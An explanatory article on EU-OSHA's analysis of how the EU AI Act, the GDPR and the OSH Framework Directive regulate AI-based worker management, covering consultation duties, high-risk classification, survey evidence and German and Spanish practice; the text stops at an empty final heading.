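# EU-OSHA on the EU AI Act and the regulation of AI in employment

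## The agency and the three laws that govern AI at work

The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) is the European Union's information agency for occupational safety and health (OSH), the prevention of physical and mental injury and illness caused by work. Since 2022 it has published briefs, reports and discussion papers on how EU law should deal with artificial intelligence (AI) used to hire, direct, monitor or rate workers. Three laws matter most. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the only one that mentions AI, and it sets conditions for selling and using certain AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs the personal data these systems use. The OSH Framework Directive of 1989, the only one whose main purpose is health at work, requires employers to prevent risks to workers' health, whatever technology causes them.

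### EU-OSHA and the standing of its publications

The EU created the agency in 1994. *Regulation (EU) 2019/126 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out its current mandate. Under Article 1, EU-OSHA supplies the EU institutions, the Member States, employers' organisations and unions with information and expertise on safety and health at work. Article 2 lists its tasks: collecting and analysing data, describing good practice, running conferences and campaigns, and giving the Commission evidence when it prepares or evaluates legislation. The list includes no power to make rules, inspect workplaces or impose fines. Under Article 2(2), the EU institutions must take EU-OSHA's expertise and studies into account before they make policy decisions, but they need not follow its advice.

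EU-OSHA's Management Board has three members from each Member State, one each for the government, the employers and the unions. The Commission appoints three more, and the European Parliament adds an independent expert who has no vote. With 27 Member States, that makes 84 votes. Adopting the yearly work programme takes two thirds of them, or 56. Governments and unions together have 54, so they need the Commission's support to adopt a programme that all the employers oppose. National focal points do much of the preparatory work. These authorities or institutes gather information for the agency and must consult their country's employers and unions as they do so. According to BAuA's *EU-OSHA*, a page from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, there are 38 focal points, since countries outside the EU also take part.

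EU-OSHA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025) sets out a modest vision of the agency's role, which is to protect workers by informing policy, supporting prevention and raising awareness. The AI Act does not reserve a place for EU-OSHA either. Recital 150, in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, lists the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the members of the Act's advisory forum. The list is open-ended but does not mention EU-OSHA.

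Outside contractors write much of the agency's research on AI, so the opinions in a publication may not be the agency's own. *Artificial intelligence for worker management* (2022), by Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues, is the main early example. Its writers worked at Tallinn University of Technology and two research companies, Visionary Analytics and Kantar, while EU-OSHA staff managed the project. According to a notice at the front, all opinions and conclusions are those of "the authors alone" and do not necessarily reflect EU-OSHA's views.

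When a commissioned report or discussion paper carries such a notice, its recommendations are those of the people who signed it, and EU-OSHA only commissioned and published the text. "EU-OSHA recommends" is accurate only for a text published under the agency's name alone, as some policy briefs and web pages are. Even then, governments, employers and unions have not necessarily agreed to the recommendation. The Management Board adopts the work programme and the budget, but the founding regulation does not give it the task of approving individual publications.

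### AI-based worker management

EU-OSHA calls the technology AI-based worker management (AIWM). Its policy brief *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, which has the same main title as the commissioned report, defines AIWM as a system that gathers data, often in real time, on the workspace, the workers and their work, and feeds those data into an AI-based system. The AI then makes automated or semi-automated decisions, or gives information to the people who decide, so a tool that only advises a supervisor also counts.

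Reinhold and colleagues cite warehouses as a common case. Software there tracks how long each order takes, how workers move, what mistakes they make and when they take breaks, and the employer uses the results to cut delays it considers unnecessary.

AIWM also includes algorithmic management, the use of algorithms to allocate, monitor or evaluate work. Shift-planning software that only executes fixed rules written by people therefore counts as AIWM, but it falls outside the AI Act, which defines AI by a system's capacity to infer its outputs from the input it receives. Neither the GDPR nor the Framework Directive limits its scope in this way.

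Most of the harms that Reinhold and colleagues describe start with the pace of work and workers' lack of control over it. Software that removes short pauses and dictates the order of tasks raises the demands on workers and takes away their say over how to meet them. In sociologist Robert Karasek's long-established model of job strain, that combination is the worst for mental health. Fast, repetitive movement also leaves muscles less time to recover. Reinhold and colleagues also list isolation from colleagues, discrimination, opaque ratings, and the temptation to skip safety steps to keep up with a target. They link these harms to illnesses ranging from musculoskeletal and cardiovascular disorders to anxiety and burnout.

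The potential benefits reported for AIWM include detecting hazards and unsafe postures, helping to monitor mental health, improving workers' engagement and supporting safety training. The evidence for both benefits and harms comes largely from existing literature and expert interviews, and it mostly describes what such systems "can" or "might" do. It is better at showing how AIWM could plausibly harm workers than how many workers are harmed.

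### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It prohibits a few practices, among them inferring workers' emotions other than for medical or safety reasons, and permits a larger class of "high-risk" systems only under set requirements. Annex III lists uses that place a system in that class, and its point 4 concerns employment:

- Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.
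- Point 4(b) covers systems for making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination, for allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

The warehouse tracker falls under point 4(b) because it monitors performance. A tool that only sends the next order to the nearest free worker might not, since it arguably takes no account of behaviour or traits. *Recital 57*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the legislators' main reason for the category, which is that such systems may affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights. That reason does not include health, although the requirements that follow from the classification do cover it.

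Article 6(3) contains an exemption. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
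- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Providers, who develop a system or place it on the market, make this judgement themselves. They must document it and register the system.

A listed system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the articles, gives the wording that such a system "shall always be considered to be high-risk". The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Performance at work is the first example in that definition, so software that scores individual workers is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. The Commission also takes a strict view of classification in its draft guidelines, which Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* dates to 19 May 2026. McCann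 FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports the Commission's position that human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

Providers of high-risk systems have the heavier duties. Article 9 requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, update the evaluation with what they learn once the system is on the market, and adopt measures to address the risks. Article 9(3) limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Risks that arise because an employer understaffs a warehouse are hard to fit within that limit, even if the software sets the pace of work.

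Article 14 also requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too readily, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

An employer who uses a high-risk system is normally its deployer. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European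 Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties for employment systems until 2 December 2027.

Article 26(7) is the provision that concerns workers most directly. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting a high-risk system into service or using it at the workplace. Article 26(7) does not require employers to ask for workers' opinions or obtain their agreement.

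artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that the Act leaves in place any duties that other laws may impose on employers to inform and consult employees. It refers to Directive 2002/14/EC, which each Member State chooses to apply either to undertakings with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. Separately, Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system.

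Article 27, which requires an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use, does not apply to most private employers. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The German technology association VDE describes the same division. A public hospital that buys rostering software within point 4(b) must make the assessment, but a private logistics company with the same software need not. A bank that must assess its credit-scoring system does not have to assess its recruitment tool for that reason alone.

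Article 2(11) allows the EU and the Member States to keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than the Act. They may also encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. The provision appears in the same permissive form in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act. It creates no new right by itself, so workers gain from it only where a legislature or the parties to a collective agreement have acted.

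### The GDPR

Data protection law applies to any AI-based worker management (AIWM) system that processes personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. EU-OSHA criticises the wording of the second condition as open to interpretation.

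The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the worker can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it applies if the warehouse software ends a contract by itself, but probably not if the software ranks workers and a supervisor with real discretion decides whom to dismiss.

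Article 35 applies before any decision about an individual. The employer, as controller, must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The EU-OSHA brief cites Article 25(1) for this duty, but that provision concerns data protection by design. The law expressly requires an assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The employer must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. Under Article 35(9), the employer must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but only "where appropriate".

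Under Article 88 of the GDPR, Member States may adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements, for purposes including recruitment, the organisation of work, and health and safety. Those rules must include specific measures to protect workers' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, particularly regarding transparency, data transfers within a corporate group, and workplace monitoring systems. Like Article 2(11) of the AI Act, Article 88 permits national rules but does not require them.

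### The OSH Framework Directive

Directive 89/391/EEC long predates AIWM, but its duties apply to risks at work whatever technology creates them. Because it is a directive, Member States must implement it through national law, which workers and inspectors will normally rely on. Article 5 requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Employers keep this responsibility when they hire outside experts, and by the same logic they should keep it when they buy software from an outside provider.

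Article 6 requires employers to avoid risks where they can, evaluate those that remain and combat risks at source. Article 6(2)(d) also requires them to adapt work to the individual, particularly to alleviate monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". The drafters probably had assembly lines in mind in 1989, but the phrase also fits a warehouse where software sets the pace. The prevention policy must cover technology, the organisation of work and social relationships together, so it includes psychosocial risks, which are health risks that come from how employers organise and manage work.

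The most specific duty for AI is in Article 6(3)(c) of the OSH Framework Directive, which requires employers to consult workers or their representatives when planning and introducing new technologies. The consultation must cover how the choice of equipment, the working conditions and the working environment will affect safety and health. This goes further than Article 26(7) of the AI Act, which only requires employers to inform workers and applies only to high-risk systems. The duty to consult also begins earlier, at the planning stage. However, it is limited to consequences for safety and health, and would not by itself cover, for example, the fairness of a promotion algorithm.

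Article 9 requires employers to have a risk assessment that covers particularly exposed groups, and to decide on protective measures. Article 10 requires them to ensure that workers or their representatives receive the necessary information on risks and prevention, and to give representatives with specific safety functions access to the risk assessment.

Article 11 requires consultation on all questions of safety and health at work and gives workers the right to make proposals. Representatives with specific safety functions must either take part in a balanced way or be consulted "in advance and in good time" on any measure that may substantially affect safety and health. They may appeal to the responsible authority if they think the employer's measures are inadequate. Consultation does not give workers a veto, although some national laws go further. Article 12 entitles each worker to adequate,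 free safety training during working hours, including when the employer introduces new equipment or technology.

All these duties protect "workers", whom Article 3 defines as persons employed by an employer, including trainees and apprentices but not domestic servants. A genuinely self-employed courier who takes orders from an app therefore falls outside the Directive. The same courier can still invoke the GDPR, and the employment category in Annex III of the AI Act extends to self-employment.

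## 2021 to 2022: EU-OSHA's reading of the draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, three years before the final text. In 2022, EU-OSHA published the policy brief *Artificial intelligence for worker management: existing and future regulations*, by Vaida Jankauskaitė, Aleksandr Christenko and Agnė Paliokaitė of the research company Visionary Analytics. All three also worked on the commissioned report by Reinhold and colleagues, and both publications carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own.

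### What the draft offered workers

Jankauskaitė and colleagues begin with the draft's list of high-risk systems, which covered much the same uses as the adopted Act, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring. The draft covered task allocation more broadly because it did not require the allocation to depend on individual behaviour or personal traits.

The summary leaves out the word "intended", which later proved important. It describes systems "used for" these purposes, but the draft covered systems "intended to be used" for them, as the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano's quotation of the text shows (De Stefano (2021), in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*).

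EU-OSHA's later web page summarising the adopted Act, *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), mentions the ban on emotion recognition at work. The page's examples of high-risk uses include law enforcement, healthcare and transport, but not employment.

Jankauskaitė and colleagues also pick out three draft provisions that directly concern health. Article 5 would have banned AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. They give no workplace example, and most AI-based worker management (AIWM) would fall outside the ban because it directs workers openly. The adopted version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), adds purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This might cover an app that misleads couriers about their likely earnings to keep them working, but only if the harm is significant.

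Under Article 7, effects on health or safety do not count as easily reversible. This is one of the criteria the Commission must consider before it adds new uses to the high-risk list, though Jankauskaitė and colleagues present it as a general rule about AI tools. The criterion could help to extend the list, but it does not require employers to do anything.

Draft Article 9(5) required providers to test high-risk systems to find the best risk management measures and to ensure that the systems work consistently for their intended purpose and meet the Act's requirements. The testing covers health only through those requirements. Software intended to raise picking rates in a warehouse works consistently if it keeps raising them, even if workers' health suffers.

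### What existing law already covered

While the draft was still under negotiation, Jankauskaitė and colleagues looked to the OSH Framework Directive for protection. The EU's health and safety directives do not mention AI, but the authors argued that the duties to assess and prevent risks, and to inform, train and consult workers, apply "implicitly" to AI-based worker management.

The argument is sound, but the paper could have strengthened it by citing Article 6(3)(c), which expressly requires consultation on new technologies. The paper is more tentative about the directive on display screen equipment, which entitles workers to information on health and safety at their workstation. It suggests that this information could include the fact that the workstation collects data for an AI system whose decisions may harm health.

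An employer with general duties still has to work out how to assess software that somebody else designed. In the Wolters Kluwer blog post *The Interconnection between the AI Act and the EU's Occupational Safety...*, Miriam Kullmann and Aude Cefaliello, also labour lawyers, describe a possible link between the two laws. The AI Act requires the provider to identify risks and tell the employer about those that remain. The employer can then use that information in the workplace risk assessment.

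The GDPR imposes no general duty to protect health at work. Jankauskaitė and colleagues include it because intrusive monitoring and misuse of personal data can damage workers' mental health, but they find it poorly suited to AIWM in three respects.

They argue, following earlier scholarship, that the GDPR rests on an outdated model in which an organisation collects data, analyses them and applies the results. This model leaves out inference. An employer might estimate someone's emotional state from typing speed, breaks and tone of voice, none of which looks especially sensitive. The criticism is fair but somewhat overstated, since the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predictions about health and behaviour. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice also held, in case C-184/20, that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts receive the same stricter protection as sensitive data.

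They next criticize the right to avoid solely automated decisions, because the GDPR does not define which effects are "similarly significant" to legal ones. Dismissal clearly qualifies, but a single instruction to work faster probably does not, even though thousands of such instructions may exhaust a worker.

The last problem is that consent is rarely a valid legal basis for processing data at work. Employees who fear the consequences can seldom refuse freely, and some employers write consent into the contract. Employers usually rely on another basis, such as their legitimate interests, so a worker can't stop the processing by refusing consent.

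The Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR that would mostly widen these gaps. According to *Everywhere at Once*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the proposal, information would no longer count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person concerned. An employer could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposed text keeps the "similarly significant" test.

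The brief's legal references need checking before reuse. It cites Article 25 of the GDPR for impact assessments, which Article 35 covers. Its list of equal treatment laws includes Directive 2002/54/EC, which concerns the marketing of beet seed and is presumably a mistake for 2006/54/EC. It also misstates the thresholds in Directive 2002/14/EC, on informing and consulting employees, as 50 employees across several countries or 20 in one. A firm with 30 employees could wrongly conclude that the directive always covers it, when that depends on which threshold its country has chosen. These errors do not affect the main argument.

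### A ceiling or a floor?

The harshest criticism in the brief comes from other people. Jankauskaitė and colleagues report the view of De Stefano and Aída Ponce del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, that the draft lacked the voice of workers and had bypassed social dialogue, the negotiations between unions and employers' organisations. They cite Ponce del Castillo alone for several further objections:

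- the draft relied on technical experts to define the rules;
- it did not settle whether the provider or the user was liable for harm;
- it let systems classed as low-risk onto the market without safeguards.

Their own, milder conclusion is that a regulatory base already exists "to some extent", with gaps across the relevant laws that include too little say for workers, weak enforcement, and no clear accountability when an AI system makes a mistake. They attribute even these gaps to the literature and to experts. They also report that seventeen business organisations and internet platforms from nine EU countries saw no need for excessive regulation, and that the general opinion in Finland was that existing laws already covered AIWM.

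De Stefano's original post complains that providers of employment systems would check their own compliance, without the independent body that some other high-risk systems require. It also complains that the Commission dropped a passage from a leaked draft that would have let the people overseeing a system reject its output without fear of negative consequences. The adopted Act keeps self-assessment for employment systems. It requires employers to give overseers training and authority, but it does not expressly protect them if their employer punishes them for overruling the system.

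The most serious criticism was that the Act would weaken existing national protection. An expert interviewed by Jankauskaitė and colleagues expected it to limit how strict AI rules could be without setting a minimum standard, so that countries with stricter rules, such as Spain, would have to relax them. De Stefano had explained in 2021 how this could happen. Several Member States ban or restrict the electronic monitoring of workers, or require employers to involve unions or works councils first. An EU regulation overrides conflicting national law, so an employer might argue that a system that met the Act's conditions was lawful throughout the EU.

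Article 2(11) of the adopted Act, which had no equivalent in the 2021 draft, removes most of this danger. Under it, the Act "does not preclude" more favourable national laws (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*), so countries can keep their limits on monitoring and adopt new ones.

The Act sets a minimum standard for employers' use of AI, which Member States may exceed. Its effect on rules for developers is less certain. Article 2(11) refers to use by employers, while recital 1 says that Member States may not restrict the development or marketing of AI unless the Act explicitly allows it. A law forbidding employers to demand more than a set picking rate would therefore be much easier to defend than one requiring every warehouse system sold in the country to have that maximum built in.

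### Intended purpose and the threshold of harm

Kullmann and Cefaliello raised two further objections in 2022, both about which systems the Act would treat as high-risk. They also published a longer critique, *Offering false security*, in the *European Labour Law Journal* that year.

Kullmann and Cefaliello object first to the idea of "intended purpose", which the draft defined as the use the provider intends, because employers can put a system to other uses. They point to technologies designed to improve drivers' safety that employers then used to monitor the drivers. They want providers of workplace software to take account of employers' health and safety duties from the start, for example by setting realistic goals and letting each workplace adjust them through collective bargaining.

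They also suggest that software could detect tiredness from vital signs and offer either a break or two hours at a slower pace. They recognise that an employer might use such data against slow workers, so they would let employers see it only in aggregated, anonymous form. That may not be enough, since a supervisor could still notice who had lighter targets.

The final Act partly answers this objection. The definition still depends on the provider, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes the same approach when it defines the safety function of an AI component. But under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer who turned a driver-safety camera into a tool for rating performance could therefore have to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems, though only if somebody noticed the change.

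Kullmann and Cefaliello also objected to recital 27 of the draft, which limited the high-risk class to systems with a "significant harmful impact" on health, safety or fundamental rights. Stress from constant monitoring builds up gradually and affects some workers more than others, so a dangerous system might seem harmless at first. They proposed adding the word "potential".

The legislators did not add it. The limit remains in recital 46 of the adopted Act, and the final text is less protective than the draft in one respect. A recital only helps to interpret the law, and the draft's binding articles treated every system on the list as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the adopted Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, which makes the degree of harm part of the binding test. This loss of protection is limited because systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.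 The Act also defines risk by the probability of harm as well as its severity, so a provider cannot rely on nobody having fallen ill yet.

### What the 2022 study found

The case for stricter rules depends partly on how much harm AIWM does. Reinhold and colleagues reviewed 138 papers, interviewed 22 experts and analysed ESENER-3, EU-OSHA's 2019 survey of health and safety management in European workplaces. They warn that research on AIWM and health is still rare, and that scholars often don't distinguish AI from simple rule-based algorithms.

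The survey has a similar limitation. It covered workplaces' use of robots that interact with workers, systems that determine the content or pace of work, systems that monitor performance, and wearable devices. These technologies can support AIWM, but they need not involve AI. They were also fairly uncommon. According to an EU-OSHA information sheet, 13% of enterprises used digital systems to set the pace of work, 10% used them to monitor performance, and 5% used wearables.

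Workplaces with these technologies reported most risks more often than workplaces without digital technologies:

| Share of EU workplaces reporting the risk | Pace-setting systems | Performance monitoring | Wearables | No digital technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 59.1% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 47.3% |
| Long or irregular hours | 32.0% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 23.7% |
| Poor communication or cooperation | 29.0% | 29.9% | 27.2% | 19.7% |
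| Fear of job loss | 19.7% | 21.7% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| Repetitive hand or arm movements | 76.8% | 76.4% | 72.8% | 62.7% |

Factories are more likely than offices to have both noisy, repetitive work and machines that set its pace, so the raw gaps are little evidence of cause. Reinhold and colleagues ran regressions that allow for size, sector and other differences between workplaces. Workplaces that reported time pressure still had 20% to 26% higher odds of using pace-setting systems, depending on the model. The link between time pressure and performance monitoring was not statistically significant. Wearable use was associated with long or irregular hours, and monitoring with poor communication, though the link with poor communication was weaker and did not hold in every model.

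The regressions cannot show that the technology caused the risks, because they use a single round of answers and hard-pressed workplaces may be more likely to buy such systems. The report acknowledges this in its technical annex, where it describes the link between robots and time pressure as more likely a sign that busy workplaces use robots. The main text is less careful and takes the results to imply that robots foster repetitive work.

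The analysis also has technical weaknesses. Adding all the preventive measures to the model for pace-setting systems cuts the sample from 12,673 workplaces to 2,794. The final models keep only the statistically significant variables, which tends to exaggerate the strength of the remaining links. And because the survey covers workplaces rather than individual workers, it cannot show whether the workers directed by a system are the ones who become ill.

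The consultation figures are more useful for the debate about the law because they describe what employers did. Among workplaces with pace-setting systems, 33.5% had discussed the technology's possible effects on health and safety with their employees. The figure was 36.2% for robots, 37.8% for performance monitoring and 50.9% for wearables. Where discussions took place, the most common topic was the need for training (77%), while only 21% covered fear of job loss.

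Experts also said in interviews that managers rarely consult workers before introducing AI and at best inform them once it is in place. One expert described an exception, an agreement that limited the use of smart glasses to six hours at a time to reduce eye fatigue. The experts concluded that regulation should guarantee worker participation. But the Framework Directive already requires employers to consult workers on the health effects of new technology, so given the low figures, enforcement seems to be at least as much of a problem as missing rules.

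### The recommendations

Jankauskaitė and colleagues mainly propose co-governance, which would give workers a say in how employers develop, buy, introduce and use AIWM. This proposal covers more than the health effects on which the Framework Directive requires employers to consult workers. They do not say whether workers could block a system, or whether the right should come from EU law, national law or collective agreements.

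They also call for repeated evaluation, because a system that learns can become dangerous after passing its first assessment. A companion policy brief on prevention measures recommends that developers assess health risks at the design stage and that employers do so when they introduce the system. Further assessments should follow periodically, with workers taking part. Specialists in programming algorithms should help, using standard procedures that have yet to be developed.

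To improve accountability, the regulation brief proposes that organisations name the managers responsible for each system. Workers would then know whom to approach, although under the Framework Directive the employer would remain responsible for their health. The brief also proposes that, where a contract gives the employer no right to demand changes to the software, the developer should have to shut the system down at once if it causes harm.

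The paper proposes that workers should be able to contest automated decisions, edit or block what an algorithm infers about them, and refuse consent without risking dismissal. The consent proposal would achieve little by itself, because employers can rarely rely on consent. The paper also calls for a right to an explanation, and Article 86 of the adopted Act provides something close. It entitles people to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which is the same test that the paper criticises as vague in the GDPR.

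On enforcement, they recommend that labour inspectorates work with data protection authorities, and that inspectors receive training and access to the relevant data. An inspector may recognise an unhealthy pace of work without knowing how the software sets it, while a data protection authority may find the data processing lawful and never consider the pace. Polish unions had already asked for their national inspectorate to be able to check automated decisions.

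The prevention brief also proposes an EU-level ethical framework on AI at work. Many of the experts behind it thought the framework would not be enough, and that employers would also have to comply with existing law on health and safety, data protection and discrimination.

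## 2023 to 2025: worker consultation and risk assessment

From 2023 to 2025 EU-OSHA ran a Europe-wide campaign, "Safe and healthy work in the digital age", as part of its Healthy Workplaces series. AI-based worker management (AIWM) was one of its five priority areas. The AI Act became law during the campaign, and the agency paid more attention to what employers and workers could do in the workplace. In *Artificial intelligence and workplace safety and health*, EU-OSHA's executive director, William Cockburn, called legislation a first step that could not make digital work safe alone. He wanted employers to inform, consult and involve workers whenever they introduced or used AI-based systems.

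### The 2024 report on worker participation

The campaign's main study of consultation, *Worker participation and representation*, came out in November 2024. Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024) asked how workers' representatives can help prevent the psychosocial risks of AIWM, and what stops them from doing so. EU-OSHA commissioned the report, but the opinions in it are the authors' own.

The review covers twelve papers published between 2015 and 2024, found by searching seven journals, and another 24 papers and reports from international organisations and research centres. Six of the twelve came from *Transfer*, an employment relations journal, and none came from the two journals closest to occupational medicine. The review is therefore more informative about bargaining than about illness. The case studies rely on earlier research and one interview with a researcher.

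Molina and colleagues argue that AIWM can harm workers directly, by causing stress through surveillance or a faster pace of work, and indirectly, by weakening the representatives who would normally notice the problem and negotiate a solution.

AI-based worker management (AIWM) is harder for a safety representative to spot than a missing machine guard, because it often runs inside ordinary scheduling or scanning tools. Workers may know that a device collects data without knowing what their employer does with the data. Representatives who do know about a system may still be unable to examine it, because suppliers keep their algorithms secret and few representatives have the training to interpret them. Some systems also keep changing as they learn. Where unions are weak or absent, as in many small firms and delivery platforms, employers can refuse to negotiate.

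Secrecy is less of an obstacle to assessing the pace of work, because counting missed breaks, injuries or items picked per hour does not require the source code. Access to the algorithm matters more when representatives want to know why the pace has risen, or whether the software treats some workers worse than others.

In the report, Molina and colleagues discuss the AI Act briefly. They describe the high-risk class correctly, but wrongly state that employers who use high-risk systems must set up risk management systems. Article 9 gives that duty to providers, and the European Commission's text of Article 26 contains no equivalent for employers. A reader could wrongly conclude that the Act requires a risk assessment of each workplace, when that requirement comes from the OSH Framework Directive.

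The authors also distinguish protective rules, which give workers rights and safeguards, from participatory rules, which strengthen their representatives. According to EU-OSHA's *Healthy Workplaces Summit 2025* (2025), a summary of the campaign's closing event, Molina described the AI Act, the GDPR and the Framework Directive as mainly protective. The Framework Directive is hard to describe that way, because it requires consultation and "balanced participation".

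### Evidence from companies

Two of the company cases show what worker representatives can achieve if they are involved early. In one, a Swedish mining company introduced a Wi-Fi system to locate workers underground after an accident trapped 22 miners in 2013. The unions insisted on anonymous data so that managers could not use the system to time breaks or measure individual productivity. Only designated supervisors may identify a worker, and only in an emergency.

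A Danish manufacturer consulted workers' representatives before it introduced smartwatches that allocate tasks. Volunteers tested the watches and reported to management, the shop steward and the safety representatives. The company then extended their use slowly and only to willing workers. Even with this consultation, workers knew little about what data the company collected.

Both companies had strong unions and a history of cooperation, so their experience may not carry over to a small firm without representatives. Neither case includes measurements of workers' health before and after.

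### Germany: an expert for the works council

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which is formally independent of the unions and has stronger rights than its counterparts in many other EU countries. A 2021 law added rights concerning AI. Molina and colleagues describe them as follows:

- The works council can call in an expert at the employer's cost when the employer introduces an AI system.
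- Employees have a right to information about technical changes that involve AI.
- The employer needs the works council's consent to use AI for personnel decisions such as recruitment, transfers and dismissals.

Section 95(2a) of the Works Constitution Act requires the works council's consent to selection guidelines, the criteria for selection decisions, when AI helps to draw them up, but not to each decision. Section 90 gives the works council a right to information at the planning stage, when the employer must also discuss the likely effects on employees.

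Works councils already had a stronger power under section 87, which requires an employer to get their agreement before introducing technical devices designed to monitor behaviour or performance. That covers much of AIWM. This helps explain why German unions, according to Molina and colleagues, think they could manage many AI risks by making better use of existing rights. Easier access to an expert helps a works council that can refuse a system but may not be able to understand it.

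There is little evidence so far that the 2021 law has improved workers' health. IBM Germany's agreement banning automated decisions about people dates from 2020, so the law cannot have caused it. An agreement at a German contact centre bans using workforce analytics to monitor individual performance and lets employees challenge decisions based on algorithms. Molina and colleagues say this can reduce stress but report no measurements. They also note that works councils rely heavily on outside support and tend to act defensively.

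### Spain: a list of what employers must disclose

Spain's Riders' Law of 2021 presumes that delivery riders are employees. It also requires companies in every sector to tell workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment. The labour ministry published a practical guide to this duty in 2022.

The guide covers software that only advises a manager as well as software that decides alone. As Molina and colleagues describe it, the employer must explain:

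- which decisions the software affects, who supplied it and whether it continues to learn;
- how far people can depart from its proposals;
- which variables it uses, how much weight each one has and what data trained it;
- its error rates and the results of any audits or impact assessments;
- the possible consequences for jobs, working conditions and equality between women and men.

The employer does not have to hand over the source code, but people without technical knowledge must be able to understand the explanation. Where a company has no representatives, workers can rely on their individual rights under the GDPR.

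This is much more detailed than anything the AI Act requires employers to tell workers, but it is only a right to information. Representatives may learn how much weight the software gives to speed and still have no power to change it. The Workers' Statute requires employers to provide the information at appropriate intervals, not specifically before they buy the software. The list does not include health as a separate item, so a safety representative would have to raise it as part of working conditions.

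There is even less evidence of effect in Spain than in Germany. A collective agreement for the banking sector gives employees the right to ask for human intervention in algorithmic decisions, but it dates from January 2021, before the Riders' Law. Later that year, the delivery platform Just Eat agreed to disclose information about its algorithm and to exclude data on sex and nationality from it. When Molina and colleagues wrote their report, the agreement was still pending the election of workers' representatives.

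### Why informing is not enough

Molina and colleagues conclude that worker representatives need access to the algorithm and the data, the technical knowledge to use them, and involvement from the earliest stages. They also want a stronger role for collective bargaining, because agreements can address risks specific to a sector or company. These proposals develop the call for co-governance in EU-OSHA's 2022 brief, and the AI Act's duty to inform workers meets few of them.

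Article 26(7) requires employers to announce a high-risk system, but not to explain how it sets targets, what risks the provider has identified or what happens to workers who fall behind. Unless other rules require more, a notice shortly before launch could be enough. According to Recital 92, the legislators wanted to guarantee this information where the conditions of other information and consultation laws are not met.

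Consultation under the Framework Directive, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (1989), gives workers a chance to change the employer's plan. The directive also gives safety representatives paid time off, training and the means to do their work. They may ask the employer to remove a source of danger and may give their observations to visiting inspectors, and the employer may not penalise them for doing either.

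The difference matters to EU-OSHA's case because prevention works best before the employer has bought and configured the software. At that stage, representatives can ask for a maximum pace of work or for team targets instead of individual ones. Once the contract is signed, the same changes may depend on whether the supplier agrees to make them. If employers followed only the AI Act, workers might hear about the system too late for the most effective measures.

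### An illustration: the warehouse

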